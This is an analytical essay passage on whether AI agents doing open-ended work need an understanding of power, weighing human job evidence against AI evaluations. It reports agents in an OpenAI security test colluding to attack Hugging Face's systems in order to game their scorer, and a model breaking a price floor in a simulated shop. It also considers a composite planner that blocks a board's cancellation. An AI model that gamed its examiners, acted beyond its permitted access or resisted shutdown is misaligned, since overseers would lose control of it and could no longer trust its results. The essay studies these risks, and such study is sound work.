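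Unlike the boss in Latour's account, the AI investigator only had to decide which expertise it needed and which advice to follow. Its team members didn't compete for its attention or hope for promotion, and they couldn't leave for another job. People had already handled the money, the approvals and the laboratory work, so the AI investigator didn't need even a local model of power.

This is good evidence for the division-of-labor hypothesis, but not against the necessity hypothesis. Swanson and colleagues call the problem open-ended, and the agents did have to find their own method, but other people chose the goal and kept the project going. The project also stopped at promising molecules. Turning one into a treatment would require a company, regulators and patients, so an AI investigator that took on that work would have many more people to understand.

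### Freelance projects

Human freelancers usually have to find clients, agree on a price and get paid, as well as do the work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents only on the work. They collected 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Each project included a brief, the necessary files and a paid professional's finished work. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least equal to the professional's.

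In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects and earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Import AI (2026) reports that the best score had risen to 16.1% by July 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, while the other models in the comparison scored 17.9% to 21.3%.

The early failures had little to do with power. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work, missing parts in 35.7% and damaged files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. But the evaluators only saw finished files, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client or working in a team. So the test couldn't show whether an agent would misread a client's hints or let a colleague take over its budget.

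That exclusion also makes the index useful here. The client has already defined the job and set aside the money, so an agent can do excellent work without knowing why the client wants it or who approved the payment. The gain from 2.5% to 41.3% shows how far AI systems can improve at skilled work when somebody else handles the politics. It shows much less about open-ended work, because the brief provides a goal and often many of the steps.

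Mathematics separates the two kinds of work even more clearly. In December 2026 Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a group of predictions from the 1980s in number theory. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*, AI agents produced the proof under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems. Ramanujan needed Hardy to vouch for him before Madras would pay for his work, whereas a company had already paid for the agents' computing, a mathematician guided them, and the proof could be checked without relying on anyone's trust.

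### Specialists who thought about their examiner

An AI system given a technical task does not always stay focused on the technical problem. In July 2026 OpenAI gave a difficult computer security test to tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. They concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

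A specialist can leave money and clients to other people but still has to satisfy whoever judges the work. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, so no amount of technical skill could earn them a pass. The scorer controlled the one thing they were trying to get, and they began to reason about how it made decisions and how they might influence it. The codebreakers had responded to their shortage in a similar way, but they only asked for help. The agents acted against systems they had no permission to touch, even though they recognized that this was outside their assignment.

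Some agents also stopped behaving like specialists. Although nobody had made any of them a manager, one agent that started with a single technical task ended up coordinating hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

The agents were partly wrong about the scorer. They thought it would check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI had apparently not included such a check. This large error didn't stop them from doing harm, just as large errors didn't stop human executives from running companies. It may even have contributed to the harm, because many of the agents were trying to get around a check that didn't exist.

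The agents were concerned with their examiner, but this didn't amount to a wish to overpower the people in charge. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that were often unreliable. One unreleased model, which OpenAI describes as highly persistent, produced most of the activity, so other models might have given up on an impossible task.

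### Needing a model of power, and having one anyway

None of these cases shows that an AI system can do open-ended work without a model of power, because people always supplied some of what was missing. They restored Cash to its post, bought the drinks, set the goal for the nanobodies and wrote the freelance briefs. The real shops somewhat support the advantage hypothesis, since misjudging customers clearly cost Claudius money. But better records and compulsory checks also helped, and Anthropic made many changes at the same time, so we can't tell how much a better understanding of people helped. A stricter test would compare agents that differ only in how well they judge customers, suppliers and rivals, with each agent running a business for a year and nobody stepping in to rescue it.

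The laboratory and freelance results make it more plausible that AI systems can do valuable work while people handle the money and politics. These results are direct observations of AI systems, so they don't depend on inferring what AI needs from how humans work. But they show only that the work didn't require a model of power. An agent that correctly edits a video may know a great deal about how companies gain power over their suppliers without needing to use it, and evaluators who look only at the video could not tell.

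In Latour's laboratory, the boss dealt with ministries and drug companies, and his colleague could stay ignorant of them. Developers, however, can give both kinds of job to the same AI model. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the price floor and then broke it when its assignment was to run a business against rivals. It was also involved in the attack on Hugging Face, accounting for roughly 5% of the activity, when its assignment was to solve technical problems alone. A model given the narrower job needs to understand less about power, but it still has what it has already learned.

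## Which conclusions carry over from human jobs to AI

An AI system that takes over a person's job may not do it the way the person did. Carlsmith warns about this, although his own argument relies partly on what human tasks seem to require. He has the impression that claims like "humans do this task using that ability, so AI systems will need it too" have a poor track record. If he is right, the fact that executives keep track of money and allies is only weak evidence that an AI executive would have to.

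### Arithmetic, Go and driving

Arithmetic is the best example of a job whose requirements for humans don't carry over to machines. Barak and Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that "computer" used to mean a person who did calculations, and that NASA relied on such people until the 1960s. They were highly skilled, but a $10 calculator now outperforms all of them. It would have been wrong to infer from human computers that fast calculation requires years of education and an understanding of numbers.

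In Go, the ability that carried over from human players to AlphaGo was planning ahead, which the game itself depends on. A human champion also knows what a tournament is and who pays the prize money, but AlphaGo's models cover only the game.

In 2021 Carlsmith wrote that people might have expected automated driving to require a lot of big-picture understanding, but the self-driving cars of the time had little. As he understood it, they combined route planning on a simple map with short-term predictions of what others on the road would do. The cars modeled other people only as traffic, which resembles a local model of power more than a general one.

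Carlsmith also mentions squirrels, which bury nuts for the winter, perhaps without anything like a human plan. Evolution gave them a routine that works as long as winter keeps coming. Training could give an AI system similar routines for office life, such as always sending a budget request to the finance director first. The system could do well without modeling power until the finance director lost influence, and such changes are common in open-ended work.

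The warning seems to apply more to how people do a task than to the information the task depends on. An AI system may not think about a council's finance chair as a person would, but its budget will still fail if the chair won't accept it. A shortcut can sometimes supply the information, as published bids could have done for the Texas power companies. Carlsmith also gives an impression of past claims rather than a count. People tend to remember the cases where AI surprised them, so the record of those claims may look worse than it is.

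### A chief executive made of separate systems

Carlsmith describes how a company might automate its chief executive's long-term planning without building any single system that has strategic awareness.

| System | What it does |
|---|---|
| Earnings predictor | Predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings |
| Plan generator | Produces plans that the earnings predictor rates highly |
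| Approval predictor | Predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical |
| Task divider | Breaks a plan into tasks for other systems |

None of the four parts is trying to raise earnings by legal and ethical means. Carlsmith replies that the combination is, and that it would plan with strategic awareness to do so. Its designers would have deliberately combined the parts for that purpose.

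Suppose the plan generator suggests buying a supplier. The earnings predictor has to allow for a rival who might bid more and a bank that might refuse a loan, and the approval predictor has to anticipate the judges' objections. The information about power is split between the two predictors, and the final plan depends on it. Human specialists can also leave this knowledge to an intermediary. Erdős could ignore money because Graham kept track of it, and Latour's scientist could ignore ministries because her boss visited them.

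Graham or the boss could have objected to a bad plan, but an earnings predictor only predicts earnings. This difference matters for safety because, if predicted earnings were highest when the board could not cancel a project, the plan generator would propose a plan that prevented the board from cancelling it, and the approval predictor would be the only check on that plan.

Whether such plans came up would depend on what the earnings predictor had been trained on. If it had been trained only on past accounts, it would have no basis for predicting what would happen if the system resisted shutdown. The system as a whole would then have only a local model of power and would fail one of Carlsmith's two test questions. So he is right that dividing up the job doesn't remove the need for a model of power, but designers may have some control over how general that model is.

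People could also do some of the parts. For example, a real panel of judges could replace the approval predictor, and Carlsmith thinks this kind of human oversight might be a useful check. But he expects pressure to automate these parts too, as people become slow compared to the rest of the system. A panel also wouldn't be much of a check if it approved whatever it received.

### Are human leaders exceptionally clever?

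Barak and Edelman draw a more reassuring conclusion from human jobs. They think AI systems will be much more useful as engineers than as chief executives. People can test a bridge design before building it, but they can't judge a company's strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. Barak and Edelman accept that AI systems may one day make long-term plans, but doubt that such systems would have a large advantage over people with their own AI engineers and advisers.

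Their main reason is that the world becomes less predictable the further ahead one looks. Heavy computation greatly improves a weather forecast for the next few days, but even with it, a forecast for a day several months away is little better than the seasonal average. If company strategy is similar, extra intelligence soon stops helping.

The evidence about leaders comes from Swedish military records. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked people's occupations to tests that nearly all Swedish men took at 18 or 19. They received a cognitive score from 1 to 9 on a written test, and a leadership score from an interview with a psychologist, based on qualities such as social maturity and emotional stability. The table gives average scores in 2011 for men born between 1951 and 1980.

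| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

The average man scores about 5.1 on the cognitive test. Chief executives of the largest companies score about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average. Leaders clearly don't score that high, so Barak and Edelman doubt that superior information processing would let an AI system win long-term contests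 against people.

The test's highest score, 9, covers the top 4% of men, so the test can't identify those who are three standard deviations above the mean. But this limit doesn't explain the result, because if most chief executives came from the top 0.1%, nearly all of them would have scored 9.

### Larger companies and other abilities

The same records also contain evidence that cognitive ability is useful to executives. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) found that chief executives' cognitive test scores rise almost in a straight line with their pay, and also rise with company size. The data cover 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some time between 2004 and 2010.

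| Company's assets, Swedish kronor | Chief executives | Cognitive score | Noncognitive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 million | 21,937 | 6.02 | 6.14 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 3,266 | 6.60 | 6.67 |
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 672 | 6.84 | 6.93 |
| Over 10 billion | 148 | 7.16 | 7.36 |

Adams and colleagues found that chief executives' pay kept rising with their cognitive scores, even among the top few percent. This is evidence against the idea that intelligence stops helping leaders at a moderate level, or that very high intelligence is a handicap for a chief executive.

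However, the two scores and height together explain only about 7% of the variation in company size and 9% in pay. Size and pay also show who gets the best posts rather than who does the work well. Among executives who had moved between companies, those with higher cognitive scores had slightly lower operating returns. Adams and colleagues suggest that struggling companies may look for better executives, which would produce this pattern even if cleverer executives do better work. The data therefore suggest that companies value cognitive ability in a chief executive, but not that it improves results.

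Barak and Edelman infer what leadership requires from who becomes a leader, which assumes that companies choose leaders well. They argue that companies pay chief executives so much that they would be unlikely to keep overlooking cleverer candidates. But Kaplan and Sorensen found that boards seem to give interpersonal skills too much weight, so boards may not choose as well as Barak and Edelman assume.

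A cognitive score also measures only one kind of ability. The median chief executive of a very large company scores higher than 83% of men on the cognitive test but higher than 92% in the interview. The cognitive test covers verbal, spatial and technical reasoning. It doesn't test whether someone can tell who will support a merger, and because men take it at about 18, it can't measure the decades of experience that come before most top jobs. Barak and Edelman think an AI system's main advantage would be processing information quickly, which is roughly what such tests measure. But an AI system might also remember every past negotiation or conduct a thousand at once, and we can't tell from the scores how much that would help.

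Even the contrast between long-term and short-term jobs is doubtful. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Perelman completed the proof, while many companies focus on the next quarter. If scientists often plan further ahead than executives, we can't learn what long-term planning requires by comparing the two groups' test scores.

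### How far beyond the best humans?

Test scores only measure people relative to one another, and the gap between the best people and a future AI system may be much larger than the gaps among people. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a fable set in a small-town chess club, illustrates how such comparisons can mislead. Mr. Humman believes he has reached the top tier of chess, where no player is simply better than another. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master, who beats him while editing an essay and playing two other people.

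Chess ratings put numbers on his mistake. Leaving aside draws, a player whose rating is *D* points lower than an opponent's has a chance of winning of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

A chess player with a 40% chance of beating an opponent is only about 70 Elo points weaker. At a gap of 400 points the chance is about 9%, and at 800 points it is about 1%. Mr. Humman could not have learned from his clubmates how far the scale went. Similarly, we can't tell from the modest scores of Swedish executives what an ability far outside the human range could do.

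However, the fable doesn't address Barak and Edelman's argument about predictability. Chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, so greater skill keeps improving a player's results. Barak and Edelman think the real world is too chaotic for greater skill to keep helping.

But an unpredictable world may be a reason to acquire power. An agent that can't predict the future can still gather money, allies and authority, which would help in most of the futures it might face. For example, a company with large cash reserves can survive many different crises without having predicted any of them. So even if Barak and Edelman are right that elaborate long-term plans are of little use, an AI system could still gain a lot from understanding power.

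### People grow up modeling one another

Children learn early who is in charge, who is angry and what other people will trade. Even Erdős and Perelman grew up among parents and teachers, so we can't learn from human occupations what competence looks like in someone with no model of other people.

Human jobs can neither refute nor prove the strictest form of the necessity hypothesis, because all working adults have some understanding of power. Nearly every chief executive can also recognize faces, but that doesn't mean running a company requires it. Testing the hypothesis would require workers with no understanding of power.

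AI systems could do open-ended work without understanding power. Carlsmith notes that the pressures shaping AI may be very different from those that shaped human evolution, so future AI systems may have much less strategic awareness than a comparison with people would suggest. AlphaGo plays Go superbly with no information about the company that owns it. A system that knew as little about people but worked on molecules might do excellent research in a laboratory that someone else paid for. Ramanujan's understanding of who had money in Madras is therefore very weak evidence about what an AI mathematician would need to know.

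### What a language model has already read

People learn much of what they know about office politics on the job, whereas a language model has read about it before its first assignment. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens a year (a token is a word or part of one), while a future AI system might train on a trillion. At that rate the worker would need 500,000 years to take in as much (Barak and Edelman say 5 million, apparently by mistake). They expect training to determine many of a system's basic abilities before it starts a job. A model has therefore probably read about power struggles in companies even if its job is only to keep a bakery's accounts.

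Leaving material about power out of the training data might not prevent a system from learning about it. Carlsmith points out that a sophisticated system could infer strategically important facts from other information, in ways people didn't anticipate. For example, a system given only a company's calendars might infer who holds power from whose meetings take priority when schedules conflict.

Evidence that a job doesn't require an understanding of power is less reassuring about an AI system than about a person, because a language model may have learned about power even if the job doesn't require it, while a person may not have. The model may still fail to apply what it learned, as Claudius did when it kept offering its staff discount.

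### One model in every post

Human organizations separate specialists from managers partly because nobody has time to learn everything. AI developers may have the opposite incentive. Carlsmith suggests that the most efficient way to automate many tasks, especially those with little training data, may be to train one system to understand broadly how the world works and then adapt it to each task. A company could then use copies of the same model as its chemist and its lobbyist.

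In a human organization, a specialist usually lacks both the manager's knowledge and the manager's access. Copies of one model share the same knowledge, so a company can separate only their access. For example, it could give the company's contacts to the copy working as a lobbyist and only test results to the copy working as a chemist. This still limits the chemist's leverage, because an agent with little to give or withhold can't bargain well, whatever it knows. But the limit fails if agents get around the access restrictions, as they did in OpenAI's security test.

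Using one model everywhere also makes intermediaries less useful, because they may share the specialist's blind spots, as Seymour Cash shared Claudius's.

Developers could build narrower systems instead. Carlsmith accepts that highly specialized systems may need less strategic awareness. Based on early research into the inner workings of neural networks, Barak and Edelman think developers may be able to extract powerful modules with only short-term goals from a system with long-term ones. If that works, the human division between specialist and manager would carry over to AI much better.

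### Does a local model lead to a general one?

Even if open-ended work requires a local model of power, the danger to the people in charge comes mainly from a general one.

The best reason to expect a local model to become general is that both require the same reasoning. A library director who can predict how the council's finance chair will react to a new branch can probably also predict, without learning anything new, how the chair would react to an open refusal to close one. The work itself may also call for the second kind of prediction. An agent running a year-long project plans badly if it ignores the chance that somebody will cancel the project, so the people who could shut it down belong in its local model along with suppliers and rivals.

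Both people and AI systems have come to consider power while doing other work. When the Bletchley codebreakers needed typists, they had to consider how their superiors would take a letter to Churchill. Claude Opus 4.8 was running a simulated shop when it began to consider how the simulation might punish collusion.

However, people often understand power very well in one small setting and know little about it in others. An investigator could spend a career learning what grant panels want and still have no way to foresee the cancellations of 2025. Much local knowledge also consists of particular facts, such as the month a council votes on its budget, which don't help anyone understand power elsewhere.

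Barak and Edelman also argue that a system trained on short tasks won't normally start sacrificing one task to do better on later ones. GPT-3, an early language model, learned to predict one token at a time. If it had been maximizing its total score over a long passage of its own writing, it could have repeated the word "blah". The first few would have scored badly, but after about ten, each new "blah" would have been easy to predict. GPT-3 doesn't do this. Similarly, even a great deal of knowledge about power might not lead a system trained on short tasks to plan beyond its current one.

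Some of the OpenAI agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which is a reason not to rely on this argument. But OpenAI may not have trained them on short, separate tasks, so they aren't a clean test of the argument.

People seem less likely than language models to move automatically from knowing their own job to a general understanding of power. They usually need a reason to think beyond their job, and even then they may not, as Semmelweis's long wait in Vienna suggests. The step looks easier for a language model because it already has much of the relevant knowledge from training and doesn't have to build a general understanding from what it learns at work. It only has to meet an obstacle that makes that knowledge relevant, as the staff shortage did for the codebreakers.

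### From a general model to seeking power

An AI system could have a general model of power and still not seek power, like the employee who could hack her company's payment system but decides not to. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that writers on AI risk often move too quickly from the claim that power would help an agent achieve many different goals to the conclusion that agents will pursue it. Agents may care about other things too, so it doesn't follow that they will pursue power, let alone far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

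Thorstad accepts that AI systems can learn the wrong goals, but says many of the known examples involve very simple systems. One learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. He thinks language models understand what people want much better than such systems do. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research, and explained why that would be wrong.

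Among people, Perelman and Karikó both understood power without seeking it. The conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because a model may answer a question well but act differently when given a job. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's agents took actions they had recognized as unethical or outside their assignment, and these systems were far more sophisticated than the one that collected keys. But nothing they did came close to an attempt to disempower humanity, and Thorstad objects that nobody has given a good enough argument for expecting one.
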